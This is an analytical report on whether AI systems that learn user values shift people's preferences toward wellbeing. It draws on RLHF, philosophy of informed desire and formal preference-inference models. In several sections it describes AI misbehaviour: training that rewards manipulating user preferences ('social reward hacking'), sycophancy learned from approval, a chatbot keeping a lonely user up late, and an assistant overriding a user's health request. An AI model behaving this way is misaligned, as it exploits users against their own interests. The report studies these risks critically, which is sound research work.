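# Whether users' preferences move toward wellbeing when AI systems learn their values

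## The question, its terms and what would count as an answer

In value learning, an AI system uses people's behaviour, ratings or statements to infer what they want, and then acts on the inference. The idea arose because a machine does what its program specifies, and people rarely manage to specify everything they care about. *The Value Learning Problem*, an early paper by Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed how to build a system that would learn what to value from labelled examples. Milder versions are now common. Music services infer a listener's taste from what she plays, and companies that make chatbots train them on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

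These exchanges can also change what people want. A person who talks with an assistant every evening may come to want different things, partly because of those conversations, and the system then learns from her new preferences. One hopeful view is that this process leaves people with preferences that are better for them. The phrase "preferences converge toward wellbeing" is too brief to state that view clearly, since it can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

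Suppose a woman who talks with a companion chatbot at night means to stop at eleven but usually stops at one. When asked what she would change about her life, she says she wants more sleep and more time with friends. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger with a similar experience, who had not set out to grow attached to a chatbot but talked with it for hours at a stretch and began to feel addicted.

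### How a system learns what people want

People first give signals, such as clicks, purchases, time spent on a page, thumbs-up ratings, or choices between two draft answers. Engineers then fit a reward model, a function trained to predict how much people will approve of an AI system's outputs. Finally, they train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, or they get a similar effect without further training by putting a stored profile of the user in the system's prompt.

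Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the best-known version, which gives the book its title and usually goes by the initials RLHF. Developers start from a language model that can already follow a user's request. They collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better. The usual reward model, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score r and puts the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

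P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has a chance of about 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scoring function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The developers then have the language model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the stage used for preferences people find hard to put into words.

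The score r is predicted approval, so if people approve of an answer because it flatters them, the flattering answer scores higher. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that RLHF and its main relatives rely on the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. These relatives include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her observed behaviour. They reject this assumption and argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. If so, a preference is evidence about what someone values, but a poor target for a system to pursue for its own sake.

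### Wants, considered wants and wellbeing

The woman's revealed preference, meaning what her choices suggest she wants, is for two more hours with the chatbot. Her stated preference, meaning what she says she wants when asked, is for sleep and friends. Her informed preference is what she would want if she had full information and had reflected carefully, and a usage log doesn't record it. It would be hasty to call one of these her real preference and dismiss the others. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, with momentary urges, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values all present at once and sometimes conflicting.

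A record of someone's choices does not show how rational that person is. Two hours of chat could come from someone who loves the conversation and thinks it is worth the tiredness, or from someone who wants to sleep and cannot stop. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot determine both what a person prefers and how rational she is, so the observer has to add normative assumptions. Choices can also be inconsistent. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports a study of two decision experiments in which about half the participants made choices that violate standard models of rational preference.

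People asked about their preferences may not answer honestly, and the wording of a question can affect the answer. According to Franklin and colleagues, makers of recommender systems have mostly given up on ratings because they predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. Relying on past behaviour is sensible for a platform that wants clicks, but it is a much weaker guide to what is good for the user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences do not suffice as a target, since a person may click on a link without gaining anything from it. People also adapt to their circumstances, a difficulty that *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone with few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation and want less than she otherwise would.

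Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants or, in a more demanding version, what one would want if fully informed. Objective list theorists say some goods, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life better apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy.

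The choice of theory affects what one concludes about the late-night user. If she stops missing her friends, an objective list theorist still counts the lost friendships against the habit, whereas a hedonist judges it by how the nights and the tired days feel. Desire theories are the hardest to apply here, because her desires may themselves be changing. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates, every morning, a strong desire for more of it. If each satisfied desire added to wellbeing, taking the drug would improve a life, which is hard to believe. The same doubt would apply to a system that created a new craving in its users and then satisfied it. Empirical studies mostly avoid the dispute and measure life satisfaction, mood, loneliness or a sense of competence.

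### Three claims in one phrase

"Preferences converge toward wellbeing" may mean that the system's estimate of a user's preferences gets closer to her present preferences (accuracy), that her preferences get closer to what is good for her (improvement), or that different users come to want the same things (uniformity).

An AI system can model people accurately without their preferences improving. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarizes work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the interview. The simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes, 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Accuracy can even work against improvement. For example, a chatbot with a precise model of the late-night user's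 habits can time its messages to keep her up.

An AI system's estimate of a user's values can also become more accurate because her values have moved toward the estimate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates an assistant that updates its estimate at each step by averaging the old estimate with the user's present values. Meanwhile, her reliance on the assistant pulls her values toward the stored estimate. A developer who watched only the prediction error would count the resulting improvement as success. The problem is harder still when the user does not yet know her own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films she likes, so her early choices are a poor guide to her tastes.

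People's preferences can improve without an AI system learning their values. In a randomized experiment reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Their subjective wellbeing rose, and afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less. Political polarization also fell, so people may have grown more alike in one respect, but the gain in wellbeing does not depend on that. One person may spend the freed evenings with family and another watching television, and both may be better off.

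Uniformity can arise without either accuracy or improvement. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with a language model that favoured one side of a debate. The attitudes the writers reported afterwards shifted towards that side. A model can have this effect without estimating the writers' values, and because the researchers chose the side, there is no reason to think the new attitudes were better for the writers. Kanwal and Tran read the evidence on recommender systems as showing that what users consume converges over time while their overall satisfaction does not rise. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) treats this kind of convergence as a harm because it moves people towards the norms of English-speaking and better-off populations.

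People's priorities can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that people's reported priorities temporarily shifted in the same direction, on average, after they talked with language models, but did not detectably converge.

### Two routes to a changed preference

A conversation can lead a person to reconsider what she wants. Suppose the chatbot asks the late-night user what she would like her evenings to look like, she realizes she has not seen her friends for a month, and she calls one of them the next day. She has a reason for the change and can explain it. Kirk and colleagues see real promise in an assistant that offers information and sound argument when the user wants them, because it could help her become more of the person she wants to be, though this may sometimes be uncomfortable in the short term.

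The other route is a feedback loop, which nobody has to intend. Developers train a system on approval, and its behaviour shifts toward whatever wins approval. That behaviour changes what the user enjoys or expects, which in turn changes her later ratings. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that common training methods treat preferences as fixed even though the system can change them, and so may reward the system for changing them. A training objective has an influence incentive when the best-scoring behaviour includes changing the user's preferences.

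In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people talk with assistants that took on particular opinions and personalities. Participants consistently preferred the assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Learning from such ratings pushes a system toward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The persuasiveness is also a concern, because an assistant that has won a user's trust by agreeing can more easily change the user's mind later.

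Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for the wider pattern, in which an AI system's social cues shape a user's preferences in ways that serve short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, over the user's long-term wellbeing. If the chatbot's score depends on minutes of chat, and each late night makes the next one more tempting, then the highest-scoring policy may be to make the woman want late nights.

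Both routes can occur in the same conversation, and a transcript may not show which one led to a new preference. Franklin and colleagues discuss telling them apart by whether the person can correctly understand how she acquired it. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character meet that standard, but subliminal influence and induced addiction do not.

### Tests of a healthier shift

In this report, a change in preferences is a healthier shift if it raises measured wellbeing, the person later endorses it when informed, and it lasts. A change must meet all three conditions because each alone is easy to satisfy in a bad way.

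In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied, and she endorses what the assistant did. She would score higher on a survey of contentment, but when she made the original request she might have been horrified by this outcome.

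The endorsement therefore has to come from an informed person, one who knows what the assistant did and what the food is doing to her. Even informed endorsement may be too weak a test if the assistant has also changed what she cares about. Kanwal and Tran likewise judge a course of events by the person's final preferences, but they separately limit how far a system may shift those preferences along the way. Requiring preferences to be durable excludes passing moods but not addictions, as Parfit's drug example shows.

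The Facebook experiment comes fairly close to passing the test. Wellbeing rose and the drop in use persisted. People also put a lower monetary value on the service, which is some sign that they endorsed the change, though a price is a poor substitute for a considered judgment.

A changed questionnaire answer alone passes none of the tests. Suppose the late-night user ranks friendship higher after talking with the chatbot than before. Her ranking is a stated preference and does not measure how her life is going. She has had no time to reflect on whether she stands by the change, and an answer given minutes later cannot show that the change lasts.

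A different answer after the conversation may not reflect a changed preference. In data from 200 people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), participants who answered the same questions two weeks apart gave the same answer to 80 percent of the General Social Survey items and only 58 percent of the items on a standard personality test. Ordinary inconsistency therefore changes about one attitude answer in five. A randomized comparison group can show whether the conversation moved the average answer, because this inconsistency affects both groups alike. Finding out whether a user sleeps more or sees her friends in the months afterwards requires a separate measurement.

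## The philosophical case that informed preferences track wellbeing

People often want things that they would not want if they knew more about them, and talking to someone is one way to learn more. Together with the more demanding desire theory of wellbeing, this suggests an argument that dialogue improves people's preferences:

1. What is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and had reflected carefully.
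2. Dialogue gives people information and prompts them to reflect.
3. Therefore dialogue moves a person's preferences toward what is good for her.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that learning some of the relevant facts moves a person's preferences closer to those she would have if fully informed. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Suppose a friend tells him that he is dehydrated but not that milk is hard to digest. He may now order two glasses. What the friend told him is true and relevant, but it has moved him further from what he would want if he knew everything.

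### From actual to informed preferences

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers moved from the simple desire theory of wellbeing to versions that require desires to be informed. Someone may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so these versions consider what she would want if she knew them. She would also have to understand this information and know the alternatives, and perhaps she could learn how an option would affect her only by experiencing it. Each added requirement makes this imagined person better informed but less like the actual person.

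Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), uses a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* quotes his definition of it as a "process of confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", vividly and at a suitable moment. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. Only facts and logic may change the desires, so he rules out evaluative language, rewards and punishments, another person's prestige, and artificially induced states such as relaxation.

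The woman who talks with her chatbot until one in the morning could try Brandt's procedure by picturing the next day's tiredness each night at eleven. If her desire for two more hours faded, it was irrational by his test. A chatbot that praised her for going to bed would depart from the procedure, even if its advice was sensible.

Some cravings persist no matter how much information a person has. Brandt accepted that desires learned early in life might persist in this way, and he counted them as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then have a rational desire to keep eating, and an alcoholic who has lost his family and job would have a rational desire to keep drinking. He suggests a third category, nonrational, for desires that information neither strengthens nor weakens. This avoids calling addiction rational, but it leaves open whether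 satisfying such a desire is good for the person. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt's procedure of testing desires against information really separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. If so, the procedure bears directly on wellbeing, though the alcoholic's craving would still count as healthy.

Railton's account handles cravings better because it makes Lonnie's good depend on what an idealized version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to want if he were in Lonnie's situation. Lonnie-Plus has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no errors in reasoning about means and ends. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Similarly, a fully informed version of the late-night user might still feel drawn to the chatbot and want not to feel that way.

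On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because of the adviser's opinion, which those same facts explain. Railton expects the adviser's recommendations to correlate well with physical and psychological wellbeing, since people care about these even on reflection. Surveys of mood or life satisfaction can test the argument only if this correlation holds. It need not hold for everyone, and Railton allows that some people may need unappealing things to flourish.

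Railton also explains how wants could improve without an adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys a 7-Up because he recognizes the sign, and by morning he feels much better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill, without learning why they help. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism, through which people keep the wants that turn out well for them when satisfied.

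Railton says the mechanism is not guaranteed to work. A person may never have the experience that would correct her preferences, and she learns less reliably when the link between an act and its result is less direct. For example, the late-night user feels tired the next afternoon, when she can blame her job. Railton also notes that consumption of refined sugar kept rising even in societies that recognized it as a health hazard. He attributes this to human biology and to patterns of production and consumption that developed together and raised both supply and demand.

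In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers the philosopher David Enoch's challenge to explain why informed desires should have more authority than actual ones. Enoch argues that improving someone's information makes sense only if her desires track a good that exists independently of them. He compares this to keeping a watch in good repair, which makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery would not be a defect. Sobel replies that information ensures the person is responding to the option as it really is. Ice cream tasters cleanse their palates for the same reason, and they need not believe that one flavour is best independently of what they like.

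This dispute matters more for defining wellbeing than for predicting the effects of dialogue. Even if Enoch is right and informed desires merely track a person's good, better information could still improve her preferences.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity, as a proposed goal for a very powerful AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. For harder questions, the AI would have to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act on those wishes where the extrapolation converges and different people's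 wishes cohere.

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is how unpredictable the person's wishes would be. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one but complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The proposal also weighs wishes by their strength and clarity, so a firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. It would require more agreement for steering people into a specific future than for keeping them out of one.

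This scheme requires people's extrapolated wishes to converge before the AI acts, and Yudkowsky does not show that they would. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt is supposed to fail visibly and safely. The psychologist Carl Rogers hypothesized that people's values converge in good conditions, which studies can test. Railton expects agreement only to the extent that people and their circumstances are alike. Two users could therefore both improve their preferences and still want to spend their evenings quite differently.

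Yudkowsky also thinks that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere with others for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky says that different precautions apply to a superhuman AI, but an assistant that guesses at a user's deeper wishes from a few conversations seems closer to the person helping a friend.

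### Whether one adviser can compare whole lives

Sobel (1994) calls the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's case as a series of imagined advisers. An adviser who has not lived a certain life lacks information that only living it provides. One who lives the possible lives in sequence carries memories from each into the next, and so does not experience the later ones as the actual person would. An adviser who forgets each life before starting another avoids this, but may reach conflicting judgments at different times, with no obvious way to decide between them.

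The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related objection, described in Norlin's (1995) review of her work. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity means deciding which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change character so completely that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

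Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her objection applies only to *full* information. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This partial idealization is less ambitious, since there may be goods she cannot understand as she is, but it describes a person who could exist.

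Another reply is to consult several advisers and weigh their judgments. Gwern cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell that compares lives in pairs and uses a points system to handle ties and inconsistencies. The ranking is meant to be accurate without being perfectly precise. A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable for her.

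These replies are good enough for small choices. The late-night user has had both rested mornings and tired ones, and she can compare them without becoming someone else. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are stronger if she is choosing between a life spent mainly with AI companions and a life spent mainly with people, because each life would give her different sensibilities.

Rosati also argues that a person may not care what her informed self wants. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, but if she has no empathy, she may not care what that self wants. Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. He proposes that an informed self's advice must be justifiable, at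 least in principle, to the person herself or to someone she has good reason to trust. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of what motivates her, so her informed self can share those ideals.

An actual conversation has an advantage over an imaginary adviser because the user can ask for reasons, reject them, or explain that she would not recognize the proposed life as her own.

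### The order in which people reflect

Railton acknowledges in a footnote that the order in which a person learns things might matter. Everyone can predict how Lonnie's wants would change if he learned one fact about milk. But many such steps lead to a single fully informed Lonnie only if their order makes no difference in the end, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". Yudkowsky likewise expects that versions of Fred in different branches of history would design different AIs after years of education.

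Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value. One problem he lists is indeterminacy. Suppose the late-night user reads about the harms of loneliness and then about the pleasures of solitude, while a duplicate of her reads the same material in reverse order. The first reader makes plans to see friends, and the second decides that she likes her evenings as they are. Both know the same facts and have thought carefully. If neither has made a mistake, there may be no fact about which of them has the original woman's informed preference. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever aim to become what an ideal process would make of them, and must actively create themselves.

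This weakens the argument for dialogue but doesn't defeat it. Ice cream testers can vary the order of the flavours to check whether it affects the result, but a person goes through a course of reflection only once, and whoever chooses the order of topics may influence what she concludes. The amount of influence probably depends on the question. Most orders might lead the woman to want more sleep but leave her undecided about changing careers. Researchers could give similar people the same arguments in different orders and measure how far their conclusions diverge.

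### Experiences that change the person who judges

Dialogue can pass on facts, but some knowledge comes only with experience. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. A human considering the change cannot tell from their recommendations whether it would be good for her as she is now.

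This is awkward for a tradition that Sobel traces partly to John Stuart Mill, who held that the best judge of two options is someone fully acquainted with both. In Paul's cases, experiencing an option changes the person judging it. Someone deciding whether to have a child could rely on surveys of parents, but Paul thinks that relying on them alone means giving up on choosing from one's own point of view. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover who one would become. A researcher can still use surveys to learn whether parents sleep badly or feel lonely, without sharing the parents' preferences. Parents' answers about whether they would do it again are weaker evidence, because parenthood may have changed the standard they use to answer.

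Ordinary questions can have a milder effect of the same kind. Railton notes that methods of sampling preferences, and even reflection on them, tend to change the preferences people express. He says claims about people's interests require caution and a "perturbation theory" to account for this interference. An assistant that asks a user to rank her values may therefore alter the ranking it records.

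She may not have had a ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people's values can be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale, and that preferences may be incomplete as a result. If the woman has never weighed friendship against solitude, a conversation that leaves her with a firm preference has helped to create it. The new preference may be good, but the conversation did not bring her closer to one she already had.

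### Adaptive preferences

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) raises a worry similar to Sen's about people who become reconciled to deprivation. The title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster, a social theorist, calls this adaptive preference formation, in which a person stops wanting something because it is unavailable, without noticing the process. He distinguishes this from deliberately giving up a hopeless wish. Both can end frustration, so asking people whether they are satisfied may not reveal which has occurred.

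In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a brick worker in southern India who did heavy labour for less pay than men received and apparently did not think this was wrong. If wellbeing were only the satisfaction of actual desires, there would be little to correct in her situation, because she accepted it. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against assuming that people in such positions cannot think for themselves. A woman may accept an arrangement she knows is unfair in one part of her life to protect something else she values. Khader criticises only preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that formed under conditions hostile to it, and that the person would probably change under better conditions.

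Suppose the late-night user's friends have moved away and her health keeps her at home. After a year with the chatbot, she no longer misses company and says she is content. Her contentment may be real, and the chatbot may be the best company she can get. But her contentment does not show that her preferences have improved, because she might have become equally content by giving up hope.

More information may not change her mind, since she already knows that other people have friends. Railton's adviser might even endorse the habit, because he has to advise her given her actual circumstances.

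Objective accounts of wellbeing can explain what the woman has lost. Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, including the ability to live with and care about other people. But if such a list defines wellbeing, a person's good no longer depends on her informed wants, contrary to what the argument for dialogue assumed. Defenders of the list must also justify it to a well-informed person who rejects an item on it. Khader's criterion suggests a practical check, which is to offer the woman a weekly lift to a club where she could meet people. If she soon came to want company again, her earlier indifference would look like an adaptation to isolation.

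### Preferences as the wrong target

Even if informed preferences do track wellbeing, a user's preferences may still be a poor target for an AI system, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues. One difficulty is how systems infer preferences from choices. Many use a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c depends on its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

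The number β stands for how rational the person is. At zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best option. For any positive β, the option with the higher expected utility is always the more probable one. If the late-night user has two options and stays up four nights in five, the odds of staying up are 4 to 1, so the model infers that

β (U(stay up) − U(sleep)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

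Staying up must therefore have higher utility for her. The model can treat an occasional late night as a mistake, but it cannot represent someone who regularly does what she would rather not do. Richer models can include such biases, but using them raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling errors from aims.

Ratings have a different weakness. People who compare chatbot answers for a developer often judge whether an answer is a good example of its kind, such as a clear explanation or a polite refusal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* makes this point and adds that the data stays fixed once developers have collected it, while users keep changing. A system can score well on such judgments without learning anything about what a particular user wants from her life.

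*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also points out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. It describes how an agent should pursue given ends, and a craving can be an end just as friendship can. Engineers who optimize a single reward function must therefore decide for themselves which preferences to privilege.

The paper instead proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which, like being a good doctor, involves more than satisfying requests. For the late-night user, this might mean answering honestly when she asks about sleep and not trying to prolong the conversation. The assistant would not need to calculate what she would want if she were fully informed.

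The proposal helps explain why exploiting a craving is wrong even when the user enjoys it. But people disagree about what a good assistant should do, and some would find a bedtime reminder intrusive. The proposal also doesn't address whether users' preferences would improve if an assistant behaved as it recommends.

### What an actual conversation must supply

Railton's adviser knows every relevant fact by definition, but an assistant has to choose a few claims to present, and some of them may be false. Lonnie's second glass of milk shows that even a selection of true claims can mislead. The facts that matter most are those that would change the person's decision, and she may not know to ask for them.

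The adviser also needs to be benevolent toward her. Shemmer gives the case of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often because this suits John. An informed self could likewise want things for the actual person because they suit the informed self. Philosophers cannot just stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, because benevolence means intending someone's wellbeing, and wellbeing is what they are trying to define. Developers do not face this circularity, but they do have to make an assistant benevolent, and training it on users' approval does not guarantee that.

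Brandt's conditions are just as hard to meet. He excluded the influence of prestige, praise and reward, which are common in ordinary conversation. A user may adopt a suggestion because the assistant sounds authoritative or because it compliments her for agreeing. Brandt also required that a person recall the facts vividly and at a suitable time, but what a user learns in a single afternoon conversation may have little influence on her at eleven at night.

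Finally, the person needs a chance to find out whether the advice was right. If the late-night user decides to stop at eleven, she needs to keep to it long enough to notice how she feels in the mornings, and be free to change her mind.

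## Formal models of learning from people whose preferences can change

To advise the late-night user well, an assistant needs to estimate what she wants, usually from her behaviour. If she stays up on 8 nights out of 10, Boltzmann rationality implies that she values staying up more than sleep, by about 1.39 units when β is 1.

Another explanation fits equally well. Suppose sleep is worth 1 unit more to her than staying up, but at eleven at night she feels a pull toward the chatbot, T, which affects her choice without making the evening any better for her. Then

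P(stay up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(T − 1)),

and a pull of 2.39 again gives 80 percent. Either she values late nights, or she values sleep and gives in. Both explanations make the same prediction for every night, so a log of a thousand nights would favour neither.

Other kinds of behaviour can be ambiguous too. If she installs an app that locks the chatbot at eleven, she may be guarding against temptation, or she may really value the late nights and have installed it after reading an alarming article about sleep. Her behaviour does not show whether her mistake is using the chatbot late at night or locking it.

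### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone never determines a person's preferences. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only her policy π, which is what she does in every situation, so any pair for which p(R) = π fits the observations. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

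Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple hypotheses, as scientists often do, doesn't help rule out absurd ones like that planner. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis. Once a program describes what the late-night user does, a few more instructions turn it into an explanation. One such explanation is that she wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, which makes her perfectly rational. A realistic account that includes loneliness and weak resolve needs a longer program.

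Every realistic account also has a reversed version of about the same length, in which all the rewards change sign and the planner changes the sign back before choosing, so the behaviour is the same. If she wants rest and company in the realistic account and often fails to get them, then in the reversed version she wants exhaustion and isolation and often fails to get those. A system that acted on the wrong account would try to make her life worse.

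The argument depends partly on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language, though "reasonable" has no settled definition here.

They don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, which suggests that they share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes. A learner needs normative assumptions like these, and it can't get them from observation alone. One candidate is "Believe what she says about her life in the daytime", which seems sensible, but her daytime remarks are just more behaviour to interpret unless someone decides to trust them.

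### When longer sessions mean less utility

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user of an online platform as having an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". It makes the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the user's own. In the opening example, a party guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour refills the bowl, though the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

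In the model, a platform shows the user one item after another. Each item is worth v̄ to system 2 on average, but takes time she could have spent on something else worth W. After each item, system 2 wants more with probability q. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also appeals to system 1 with probability p, in which case she automatically moves on to the next one. If system 1 does not act, system 2 decides whether she continues.

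Without system 1, an average session lasts 1/(1 − q) items, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. A longer session then does mean a happier user. With system 1 she may keep going after system 2 is done, for p/(1 − p) more items on average, and each of those costs her W. If the two systems act independently, then

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W p/(1 − p).

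With v̄ = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the user views 6 items on average and gains 9 units. If the platform switches to more compelling content, raising p to 0.9, her average session grows to 14 items and her gain falls to 1. At p = 0.92 her expected gain is negative, and system 2, which can foresee this, keeps her off the platform. As p increases, then, engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why people who spend hours on a service sometimes suddenly delete their accounts.

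Raising q has the opposite effect on her. With p back at 0.5 and q at 0.9, the average session is 11 items and she gains 19. So more engagement means less utility when the total loss from the extra unwanted items, W each, exceeds the total gain from the extra wanted ones, v̄ − W each. Session length alone cannot show which kind of item has increased. The formula for session length also doesn't include v̄, so a platform could make every item better for its users without changing how long they stay, as long as p and q remained the same.

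Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only objective is its users' welfare, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour and would remain without a profit motive. They suggest that platforms collect other data, even a small amount, to learn which content people consume on impulse, like chips, and which they value on reflection, like salad. But their conclusions depend on defining welfare by the preferences of system 2, the deliberate part of the mind. Some people are needlessly strict with themselves, and for them an extra hour spent on impulse may be better than stopping.

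### What a Bayesian learner converges to

Some writers on AI alignment forums are more optimistic, and argue that value learning converges on human values because of how it is designed. Designers give the system the goal of acting on human values, starting probabilities for what those values might be (its priors), and a rule for updating these probabilities on evidence. As long as the priors are not badly wrong, evidence should correct the remaining errors. Large language models make this more plausible, since their training text contains a lot of information about what people care about.

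The rule for revising probabilities shows how Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits this argument. For two hypotheses A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Let A be the hypothesis that she values late nights, and B the hypothesis that she values sleep but gives in to staying up late. Both assign the same probability to anything in the log, so the ratio of those probabilities is always 1. A learner that starts by giving B twice the probability of A will still do so after a thousand nights.

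Defenders of the argument can accept this, because they already require good priors. Many people have written about regretting their late nights, and a language model trained on their writing would probably favour B from the start. That may be the sort of shared human assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. The defenders also accept that there may be no single correct endpoint, but they say a system can still improve as long as all the acceptable endpoints lie in roughly the same direction.

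Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the claim about accuracy, not the claims about improvement or uniformity. It also works best if the user's values don't change while the system learns them.

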